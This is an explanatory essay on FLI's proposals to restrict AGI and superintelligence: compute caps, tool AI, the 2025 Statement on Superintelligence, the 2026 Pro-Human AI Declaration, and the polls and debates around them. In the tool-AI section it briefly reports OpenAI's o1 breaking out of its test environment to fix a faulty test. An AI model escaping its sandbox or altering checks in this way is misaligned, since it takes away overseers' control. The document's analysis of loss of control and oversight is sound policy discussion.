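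He presented the moratorium as a way to protect the presidency from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority". He also wanted every advanced system to have an off-switch that would stop it automatically when it behaved dangerously, after which only a human could restart it. He proposed making models capable of superhuman persuasion illegal. His other recommendations covered job losses, whistleblowers, monopolies and a council of religious leaders to advise on AI.

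Van Beek and Aguirre both wanted chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence, but for different reasons. In Aguirre's plan, the chips would help the United States and China hold each other to a common limit. Van Beek wanted them to keep foreign adversaries from using America's best models, and he wrote of "maintaining global dominance". That wording was more likely to appeal to the administration, but it could also feed Chinese suspicions about American proposals for restraint.

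| Question | *Keep the Future Human* | The Action Plan submission |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Governments, above all those of the United States and China | The Trump administration |
| What is to stop? | Models above the compute caps, and AGI without a licence | Developing AI that could escape human control; superhuman persuasion |
| For how long? | No end date | No stated period |
| What would end the restriction? | An international agreement to raise the caps; for AGI below them, an approved safety case | Not specified, beyond time to develop safeguards |
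| Who enforces it? | National regulators, courts and chipmakers, later with an international agency | Federal agencies, though none has the job of enforcing the moratorium |

### Would tools stay tools?

The main objection to tool AI is that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents are worth more. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early and influential case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to the proposal that AI should only make predictions and suggestions, with humans approving and carrying out every action.

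Part of Gwern's argument is economic. If a programmer costs $800 a day, a tool that halves the time a one-day task takes saves $400. An agent that finishes the task alone, but needs an hour of checking at $100, saves $700. The programmer can also run several agents at once. A company that sells only the tool will therefore lose customers to one that sells the agent.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they learn from the results of their own actions and can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think. A system that relies on people to supply its data can't do this. If Gwern is right, a ban on autonomy would leave people with tools that are less convenient than agents and worse at solving hard problems.

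*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a more recent version of the argument. It adds that developers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The testers had already given o1 a goal and the means to run commands, so the incident is better evidence that agents take unexpected initiative than that a passive system will become an agent by itself.

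Events have supported the economic argument. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes how some technology commentators declared at the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived, after Anthropic updated its programming agent, Claude Code, which could then complete complex tasks more reliably and with far less supervision. By late 2026 the leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

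Aguirre had accepted much of this in advance. In the 2024 version of his essay, he put a 90% chance on developers being able to raise AI's agency to a high human level by combining techniques they already knew, and another 5% on larger models being enough. In a footnote to the 2025 version, he conceded that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggested deliberately training models to plan badly, or training oracles to avoid questions about what to do.

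In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre agreed with the interviewer that markets mostly push towards systems that are general, intelligent and autonomous. He said the cost of computing pushes slightly the other way, because using an enormous model for every small task is wasteful. He didn't think this would be enough, and said governments would have to act, as they have in almost every other major industry. He also feared that AI companies were becoming too large and powerful for governments to regulate in the normal way.

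This is a reasonable answer to the economic argument. Gwern predicts what companies will do if nobody stops them, and Aguirre wants a law because he expects the same. Laws ban many profitable products, but this one would have to hold back the version of AI that customers value most, in every country with enough chips to run it.

Aguirre's answer to the technical problem is weaker. A modest piece of software that feeds a model's answers back to it and lets it run commands may be enough to turn an oracle into an agent. If regulators apply the word "easily" strictly, almost every general model with expert abilities belongs in RT-3, and few powerful oracles count as safe. If they ignore the word, a company can license a model as a tool and leave its customers to make it autonomous. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold avoid this problem because extra software will not turn a program that predicts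 protein shapes into a general agent. The case for tool AI is therefore much stronger for science than for general assistants and office work.

By May 2026 Aguirre was describing the alternative in more practical terms. In the FLI podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he argued for tools built for specific purposes, with legal liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model. External guardrails can work even if the model is able to act by itself. For example, they could restrict which accounts an agent can use or which commands it can run. But they need constant maintenance, and someone with a copy of the model could run it without them.

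### Products already on sale

When Aguirre published the essay, companies were still trying to build full AGI by his definition. In July 2025 he still described autonomy as the part they had not solved for general systems. The scheme would therefore mostly have stopped future products.

If the proposal were applied as written in late 2026, it would probably affect products that people use every day. An agent that does a day of programming without help is autonomous. If the model behind it also matches experts in a broad range of other fields, the system is AGI for licensing purposes and belongs in RT-3. Some companies could argue that their models are not reliable enough to count as experts, or that a programmer who reviews the finished work provides significant oversight. The second argument conflicts with Aguirre's view of control, which requires a person to be able to see what a system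 is doing and correct it in time.

Developers could keep selling RT-3 products only with approval. They would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and show that the model is aligned with human values, and current methods for doing either are imperfect. They also could not obtain approval before training, because the models have already been trained. The tiers have no exemption for existing products, and the pause in Aguirre's example covers only new training runs. A government adopting the scheme would have to write a transitional rule, withdraw the agents until their developers produced adequate safety cases, or make the developers remove the features that let the models work alone.

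Any model above 10²⁷ FLOP would be illegal, whatever its developer could prove. Companies rarely publish their compute, so outsiders can't be sure which products the ban would cover. Regulators could raise the cap again to spare those products, as Aguirre in effect did between 2024 and 2025, but a cap that rises with each generation of models doesn't limit development. Withdrawing the products would take them away from businesses that had reorganised their work around them. Aguirre had given this as a reason to act early, warning that a deployed system is "exceedingly difficult to roll back".

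## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence demand, and invited the public to sign it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

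Tegmark had proposed a conditional prohibition a year earlier, and Aguirre had worked out compute caps and licences, but each wrote in his own name. This time FLI itself made the demand, with almost no detail. In a short paragraph above the sentence, FLI explains that leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. It says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush. People who privately object may keep quiet if they think they are alone, and a long list of names shows them that others agree.

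### What the sentence would prohibit

The sentence calls for a prohibition, which only a state can impose, but it doesn't name any state. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025) reported it as an appeal to AI companies. By contrast, the 2023 letter addressed the laboratories first and governments second.

The statement applies to fewer systems than Aguirre's plan, which called for licences for AGI and a cap on all large training runs. Under the statement, a company may build AGI as long as it stops short of superintelligence. But the statement covers development, which the licensing letter of October 2023 did not, so a superintelligent system would be illegal even if it never left the laboratory.

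Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they could break this rule without intending to. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, explained how he understood the text he had signed. He took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of being the direct cause of superintelligence. On that reading, someone has to estimate the chance before training starts and decide how much is "substantial". FLI supplied no threshold for this, in FLOP or in anything else. (The pause letter's reference to GPT-4 was vague, but it did point to an existing system.)

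The operative sentence also does not define superintelligence. The paragraph above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release sets a lower bar, requiring only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but was poor at negotiating and at running a long project might well be superintelligent under the press release's definition, but it clearly would not be under the statement's. Legislators who have tried to write such a ban have had to choose between definitions like these.

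### Who would decide that the conditions hold?

FLI doesn't say which scientists would count toward a scientific consensus. AI researchers know the technology best, but many of them work for the companies that would profit from it. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning about extinction, while LeCun thought it premature to discuss the safety of systems that nobody could design. Whether a field this divided has reached "broad" agreement depends on who judges it. FLI required 90% approval for each Asilomar principle, but it has set no threshold for this consensus.

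The wording also requires agreement that superintelligence *will be done* safely. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. Read strictly, the condition therefore covers the developer's conduct as well as the state of the research.

Public buy-in is even less definite. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a run of good opinion polls, in one country or in many. Developers could also try to win public support themselves, and a company with a billion users has unusual means of persuading them. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory and former OpenAI employee, who recalls colleagues there saying "We need to sell the public on AGI" because people would otherwise not let them build it.

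The prohibition could be lifted only if both conditions were met. If scientists were satisfied but voters still objected because they feared for their jobs, it would stay in place. Tegmark's 2024 plan did not require public support.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement is a ban. The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes Russell as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He thought it simply required adequate safety measures. In the same release, Tegmark says that "experts want to ban it". The statement is a conditional prohibition. Like a pause, it can end, but nobody ever has to end it, because "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. People who expect the prohibition to last five years can therefore sign it alongside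 people who hope it will be permanent.

| Question | The Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Nobody by name, though only governments could impose a prohibition |
| What is to stop? | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long? | No end date |
| What would end the restriction? | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, together with strong public buy-in |
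| Who enforces it? | Not specified |

### The launch and the signatures

The statement launched on 22 October 2025, and Nolan's article appeared that morning. FLI's press release is now dated 27 March 2026, and its index of open letters lists the statement under 22 September 2025, but both dates are misleading.

The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Virgin founder Richard Branson. Five were Nobel laureates. The political range was new for FLI. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signatories included the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two American evangelical leaders, an AI adviser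 to the Pope, Prince Harry, Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted the absence of Altman and Amodei, both of whom had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this statement either. Some of the companies' employees did, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to FLI's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

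Roughly nine tenths of the signatures the statement had by June 2026 came in its first five or six weeks, when it was in the news. On 22 October The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) put the number at more than 800, and Nolan put it at more than 1,000. By that evening FLI had announced over 15,000. Mowshowitz gives 32,214, a count from no later than 27 October, and the October newsletter gives about 65,000. The statement's website showed 71,390, probably in early November, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the newsletter for November, reports more than 120,000. By June 2026 the total on FLI's index had risen only to 134,015.

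The statement has about four times as many signatures as the pause letter. FLI verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has its staff review the names, so the list is probably more reliable than the pause letter's, which embarrassed FLI in 2023. As with the pause letter, not every signatory fully agreed with the text. Nate Soares of MIRI supported the statement, although he would have written a different one.

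### The launch poll

FLI released a poll alongside the statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and through a panel. It weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Most people have no settled view of superintelligence, so the pollsters explained it first. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples such as inventing technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read that many researchers thought such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of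 "extreme risks". Respondents also rated lists of benefits and dangers. The answers therefore came from people who had just spent several minutes thinking about the subject in FLI's terms.

FLI's best-known result is that 64% of respondents did not want superhuman AI until it was safe. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this group more fully as those who wanted to wait for proof of safety and control or who thought people should never develop superhuman AI. Of all respondents, 30% gave the second answer, which leaves 34% who shared the conditional position of FLI's statement. The 30% want a permanent ban, though they would presumably accept the statement as better than nothing.

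In a separate question, an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe also received 64% support. In another, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. Respondents could support several approaches, and at least 37% must have favoured both a pause and continued slow development, since the two figures add up to 137%. They may have wanted one after the other, or they may have supported anything that sounded careful.

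In saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", Tegmark counted everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. His 95% includes about 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and another 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. The figure is fair evidence that few people want rapid development, but it reveals little about how many want a prohibition.

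Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of current AI. Of those who scored high, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low, so ignorance of the technology does not explain the opposition. But self-described experts and people who used AI every day were less concerned.

In June 2026 a different organisation, the AI Policy Institute, ran a survey that comes close to an experiment on how much the results depend on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, one of which was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

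| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban proposed in the survey fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose standards instead. The AI Policy Institute concluded that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for a prohibition. The result doesn't directly test support for FLI's statement, because the survey's ban would have stopped the next ordinary model as well as superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is much closer to FLI's position, but respondents could only agree or disagree, not choose another policy.

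In both surveys, people consistently reject haste and want someone to check the technology first. Whether they appear to want a ban depends heavily on how the question is worded. This is also a problem for FLI's second condition, strong public buy-in, because a government that wanted to show it could choose the wording that produced it.

### Would a ban need unchecked power?

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan thought that anyone who really tried to stop superintelligence would need a "global organization with essentially unchecked power".

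Ball explained the reasoning in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from that November. He argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so researchers have to build it, or large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. Under a prohibition, only a specially authorised group, perhaps a cartel of governments, could do this, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball considered this dangerous in itself, and he also doubted that countries would cooperate well enough to set up such a group.

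Ball objects to the statement's conditions for lifting the ban. He told the statement's defenders that he would have kept quiet if it had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

Some replies defend the statement's vagueness. Scott Alexander argued that people can first declare a goal, as opponents of slavery did, and work out specific plans once it is clear how many share it. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

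In the debate, Tegmark gave a more concrete answer. He said that the law didn't need to define superintelligence. Instead, an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Each company would then have to convince independent experts that its system would not cause these harms. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban on superintelligence.

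That shift removes much of the monopoly objection, because any company could apply for a licence. But the comparison with medicines is imperfect, since a drug company develops a drug and tests it on volunteers before the FDA approves it for sale, whereas FLI's statement forbids development. Tegmark's other example, nuclear power, fits better. A company has to calculate the risk of a meltdown before it gets permission to build a reactor, and engineers can do that because they understand reactors well. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so the agency would turn down every applicant, which would again raise Ball's question about who does the research.

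Supporters might reply that researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. This would avoid a monopoly, but researchers would eventually have to extrapolate from those systems to a much more capable one, and scientists may never agree that the extrapolation is sound. The statement does not address whether research should be exempt.

Ball also expected interest groups to capture any such regulator. General AI affects almost every occupation, so the agency would soon face pressure to refuse models that threatened people's jobs. FLI's requirement of public support makes that pressure almost certain. Ball sees it as a way for established businesses to block progress, while someone who thinks people are entitled to reject a technology to protect their jobs will see it as democracy working.

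Ball's alternative was to let standards develop from experience over a decade or more. In the meantime, courts would make companies pay for harm, and governments would guard physical bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He conceded that liability fails when the damage is greater than everything a company owns. Tegmark thought learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars but could not work for hydrogen bombs or superintelligence, where one mistake is too many. When he asked whether Ball's standards might arrive only after superintelligence did, Ball said "Maybe." Ball didn't expect any leading company to release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Even if he is right, people could lose control of a system during development.

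### Could anyone ever lift it?

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met FLI's two conditions. The printing press, cars and television all caused alarm when they were new. The reader suspected that the conditions were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

The inventors of those technologies needed nobody's permission, but drug companies do, and regulators approve new drugs every year. A requirement to show safety in advance therefore isn't necessarily a permanent ban. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe and thought the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. Tegmark spoke of possibly building it safely in 20 years.

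But FLI's conditions are harder to meet than the FDA's. FDA officials decide whether to approve a drug after a trial, and they don't need a consensus of the whole profession or public support. A trial also gives sceptics results they can check. Without an equivalent for superintelligence, scientists who began with different expectations would have little reason to agree, and the prohibition could last for decades even if the technology had become safe. People who think the danger is extreme will accept this, but anyone who wanted a temporary measure would need FLI to specify who would decide when to lift it and what evidence would be enough.

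### The cost of waiting

In his opening statement, Ball described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compresses a century of science into five or ten years, and is a better lawyer and programmer than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but he feared that a legal definition of superintelligence would ban it. Parts of his forecast came true early, as AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics by late 2026. Those systems were not superintelligent by the statement's definition, which supports Ball's view that great benefits can come before superintelligence. It also supports FLI's position, since a ban using that definition would not have prevented those systems.

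In the launch poll, two thirds of respondents thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Almost exactly as many thought possible extinction was a good reason not to.

Several signatories answered that people can get the benefits without superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted rapid development of tools that cure diseases and called smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary". Tegmark pointed to AlphaFold, and to self-driving cars that he believed could soon save over a million lives a year. He said people would be much better off building superintelligence safely in 20 years than rushing to build it in three.

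The size of the trade-off depends on what superintelligence would add to those tools. Suppose it would prevent 20 million deaths a year that tools could not. Waiting 17 years longer would then cost

17 × 20 million = 340 million lives,

or about 4% of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. If tools are so good that superintelligence would prevent only 2 million further deaths a year, a reduction of 0.4 points is enough. Adding future generations would make the case for waiting stronger still. The figures are invented, but they show why Tegmark insists on tool AI. The more it can do, the less a prohibition costs, and the smaller the danger has to be to justify one.

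### Is superintelligence the wrong target?

Krishnan dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter, although he had also said he didn't expect even AGI any time soon. Mowshowitz found this inconsistent. If superintelligence is many years away, banning it would hardly affect anyone's work for now.

A prohibition can use up attention even if it affects nobody. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put institutional reform and societal resilience first in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do.

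Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is resilient whether the attacker used a frontier model or no AI at all, and people can fund its backup systems without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

Tegmark's reply to Ball also applies here. Resilience helps people survive a mistake and learn from it, but he believes that losing control of superintelligence would leave nobody to learn. The disagreement is partly about speed. If AI's effects arrive only as fast as organisations change, governments have time to build resilience. But people could lose control of a system inside a laboratory before most organisations had begun to use it, and better institutions might then come too late.

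A government can fund resilience and ban superintelligence at the same time, but the two may be harder to combine politically. Ball preferred practical, incremental measures and warned against polarising the subject. Mowshowitz disagreed with him about the statement but had seen the same problem with the 2023 pause letter. He had declined to sign that letter but was at first glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to welcome it, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

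## The 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration and the campaign around it

On 4 March 2026 FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles it had worked out with unions, churches, parents' groups and political activists. One principle repeats the October 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence. The other 32 cover subjects from off-switches to corporate bailouts, and many concern products people already use.

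### How the coalition wrote it

FLI first tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan, then brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders sat next to union officials, and left-wing organisers next to allies of Donald Trump. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the organisers' own documents, which are a better guide, give the dates as 26–28 January. Those dates appear on FLI's copy of the declaration and on the meeting's website, which contains a draft.

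FLI left the AI industry out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate other events. The website lists the head of Conjecture, a small AI safety company, so "industry" meant the large developers. At Asilomar, company staff could have voted down any limit on their own work. Aguirre told Nguyen that FLI was not trying to redo Asilomar. He said former colleagues now ran large companies that were racing one another to AGI with the American government's backing.

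One objection to the 2017 principles was that the people building AI had helped choose the rules. Leaving out the companies deals with that objection, but the meeting was still closed and FLI still picked the guests.

The coalition wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's (2026) *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend but helped with the drafting. FLI wrote the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions. Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which also signed, says Aguirre used the same phrase when he opened the meeting. She describes sessions on wealth and power, human dignity, and personal freedom and privacy. Three of the declaration's five parts have nearly the same subjects,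 so FLI had probably settled much of the structure before anyone arrived.

Even the least popular principle had 94% approval, with only five or six participants withholding it. This exceeds Asilomar's 90% threshold, but agreement was easier to reach when the companies that would bear most of the burden were absent.

### The five parts

The first part, on keeping humans in charge, contains the prohibition on superintelligence. It also calls for off-switches and says that highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control should undergo independent review before development starts.

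The second part, on concentrated power, opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies, and requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and civic life. The third part covers family life and children. Before releasing a chatbot, AI companies would have to test whether it increases suicidal thoughts, as drug companies test medicines. AI companies would also have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.

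The fourth part, on liberty, bars AI systems from becoming legal persons and lets people have their data deleted from training sets. The fifth part makes developers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. It also holds AI systems to professional duties, so one that gives legal advice would have to disclose conflicts of interest, as a lawyer does.

| Question | The Pro-Human AI Declaration |
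|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | AI companies and, by implication, governments |
| What is to stop? | Developing superintelligence; designing AI that can copy or autonomously improve itself; products that exploit children; legal personhood for AI |
| For how long? | No end date |
| What would end the restriction? | For superintelligence, scientific consensus and public buy-in; for the others, nothing |
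| Who enforces it? | Courts and independent overseers, but no named body |

### What changed since Asilomar

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | The declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions to AI | Humans choose "how and whether" | The same |
| Racing | Developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Nobody may develop superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures | Nobody may design AI that can improve itself autonomously |
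| Harm caused by AI | It should be possible to find out why | It should be possible to find out why, and who is responsible |
| Autonomous weapons | Governments should avoid an arms race | No separate principle, though AI must not control weapons of mass destruction |

The declaration keeps the sentence on delegation almost word for word, and it still doesn't specify which humans should choose. The new principle on democratic support partly addresses this, at least for decisions large enough to transform work or society.

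The 2017 Asilomar principle "Race Avoidance" permitted racing. Its counterpart in the 2026 declaration, "No Superintelligence Race", is broader than its title, because it would also forbid a developer with no rivals from building superintelligence.

The declaration's prohibition is slightly weaker than the one in FLI's October 2025 statement, which required a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely. The declaration requires only a consensus that it "can be done" safely, so scientists who doubt that companies would use a safe method could still join the consensus. The declaration also prohibits superintelligence "until" the conditions hold, which suggests that the ban would then end, whereas the statement never required anyone to lift it. Both changes may be unintentional.

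On self-improvement, the declaration is much stricter than the Asilomar principles, and stricter than its own principle on superintelligence, because it sets no condition under which developers may go ahead. How much it prohibits depends on the word "autonomously". If AI agents write nearly all the code for the next model while researchers choose the experiments and approve the results, a company can argue that people are still improving the system. That argument fails if the agents also choose the experiments and start the training runs. Most real cases will fall in between, and the declaration sets no test for them.

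The declaration's language is firmer overall than that of the Asilomar principles. The word "must" appears in 15 of its 33 principles, compared with 3 of the 23 at Asilomar. But the declaration's principle on superintelligence uses only "should".

### New principles and new allies

The declaration has several principles about children, whom the Asilomar principles did not specifically address. These match the concerns of people who signed it. One signatory, Megan Garcia, sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, the first such lawsuit in the United States. Weingarten said that her union's guidelines for AI in schools were remarkably similar to FLI's views, and that the two organisations had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it.

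Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposed criminal penalties for executives only in the worst cases involving AGI. The declaration extends them to executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children. Parents worried about chatbots and researchers worried about extinction can therefore support the same provision.

The principle against AI personhood appeals especially to religious and conservative groups. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Richardson reports that participants worried about chatbots gaining legal protection for their speech, which would blur the line between people and machines. Several allies helped draft the declaration, so it is hard to tell whether these principles attracted them or came from them.

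The declaration has now been signed by 908 individuals and 313 organisations. These numbers cannot be compared with the 134,015 signatures on the superintelligence statement, because FLI invites only organisations and prominent people to sign the declaration. The organisations range from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to a travel website. The AI industry was excluded from the drafting, but the individual signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division.

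### The poll

Three weeks after the New Orleans meeting, FLI and the firm Tavern Research polled voters on the principles. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. The pollsters weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and adjusted for how well people did on attention checks, which included questions about invented politicians.

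The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 1,004 people would have one of about 3.1. The weighting therefore left the survey about as precise as a random sample of

(0.98 ÷ 0.047)² ≈ 435 people.

On superintelligence, 69% agreed with a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, 9% disagreed, and 22% did neither. That 69% was the lowest agreement for any of the 19 individual principles whose results FLI describes, though some others were within the margin of error. The most popular principle, with 85% agreement, was that humans should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override AI.

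Respondents could agree or disagree with the prohibition but couldn't choose another policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey four months later, support for a broader ban fell by two thirds when voters could choose mandatory safety standards instead. FLI's 69% is good evidence that few voters object to a prohibition, but it doesn't show that most would prefer a prohibition to ordinary regulation.

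Other questions did offer a choice. Respondents preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge to one that favours fast progress and avoids heavy rules, by 80% to 10%. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% chose the first approach, as did 73% of Trump's. But that approach combined human control with privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability, so someone who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose it.

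### Advertising in five states

FLI launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", on 9 February, before it published the declaration. The campaign could cost up to $8 million, more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all its media and outreach in 2025. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) named Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the campaign's first states, several of which were considering new AI laws. As a charity, FLI can't endorse candidates, so it campaigned on the issue.

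Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, reported that FLI was spending $1.2 million in that state on television, streaming and online advertising. The two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show carpenters, farmers and parents with their children. The narration says people have always had tools, but tools "never replaced the people who held them". This is Aguirre's argument for tool AI, put in a way that doesn't require defining autonomy or generality.

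The advertisements call for "common-sense" safety standards and do not mention a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that outside testing before release was the "bare minimum", and that people had "a year or two to get a handle on things". A rule requiring such testing would not cover systems that stay in the laboratory, and neither would the licensing FLI supported in October 2023.

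In March, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. FLI's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* calls this the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation.

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme who attended the New Orleans meeting, told Nguyen that people could inspire a pro-human movement but not "engineer" one with money or media.

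### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 FLI hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump to use his summit with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill with the same aims earlier that month. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips.

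Both men wanted to slow AI down, but their plans for China are hard to combine. A treaty requires China's consent, and Beijing is less likely to give it while Washington is trying to cripple China's AI industry. The summit did not produce the treaty Sanders wanted.

Other speakers had more immediate aims. *Scoop*, Curi's (2026) preview for Axios, described Garcia's campaign for laws to protect children from social media and AI. Weingarten wanted politicians to treat safety as equal in importance to innovation, and cited an agreement in which Microsoft had promised not to train AI on students' data. The programme also included Republican and Democratic legislators, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety. Curi thought it was far from certain that such alliances would lead to policy.

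### From superintelligence to self-improvement

When FLI addressed governments and companies in the second half of 2026, it concentrated on recursive self-improvement. The immediate cause was a post by Anthropic on 4 June. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company warned that AI might soon design and develop its own successors, which could increase the risk of losing control. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, with a way for laboratories to verify that their rivals had done the same. In a report the day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide such matters.

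FLI welcomed the warning. FLI's *Statement* (2026) of 8 June noted that nobody had heeded FLI's 2023 call for a pause, and quoted Aguirre as saying FLI was ready "to work with anyone who agrees".

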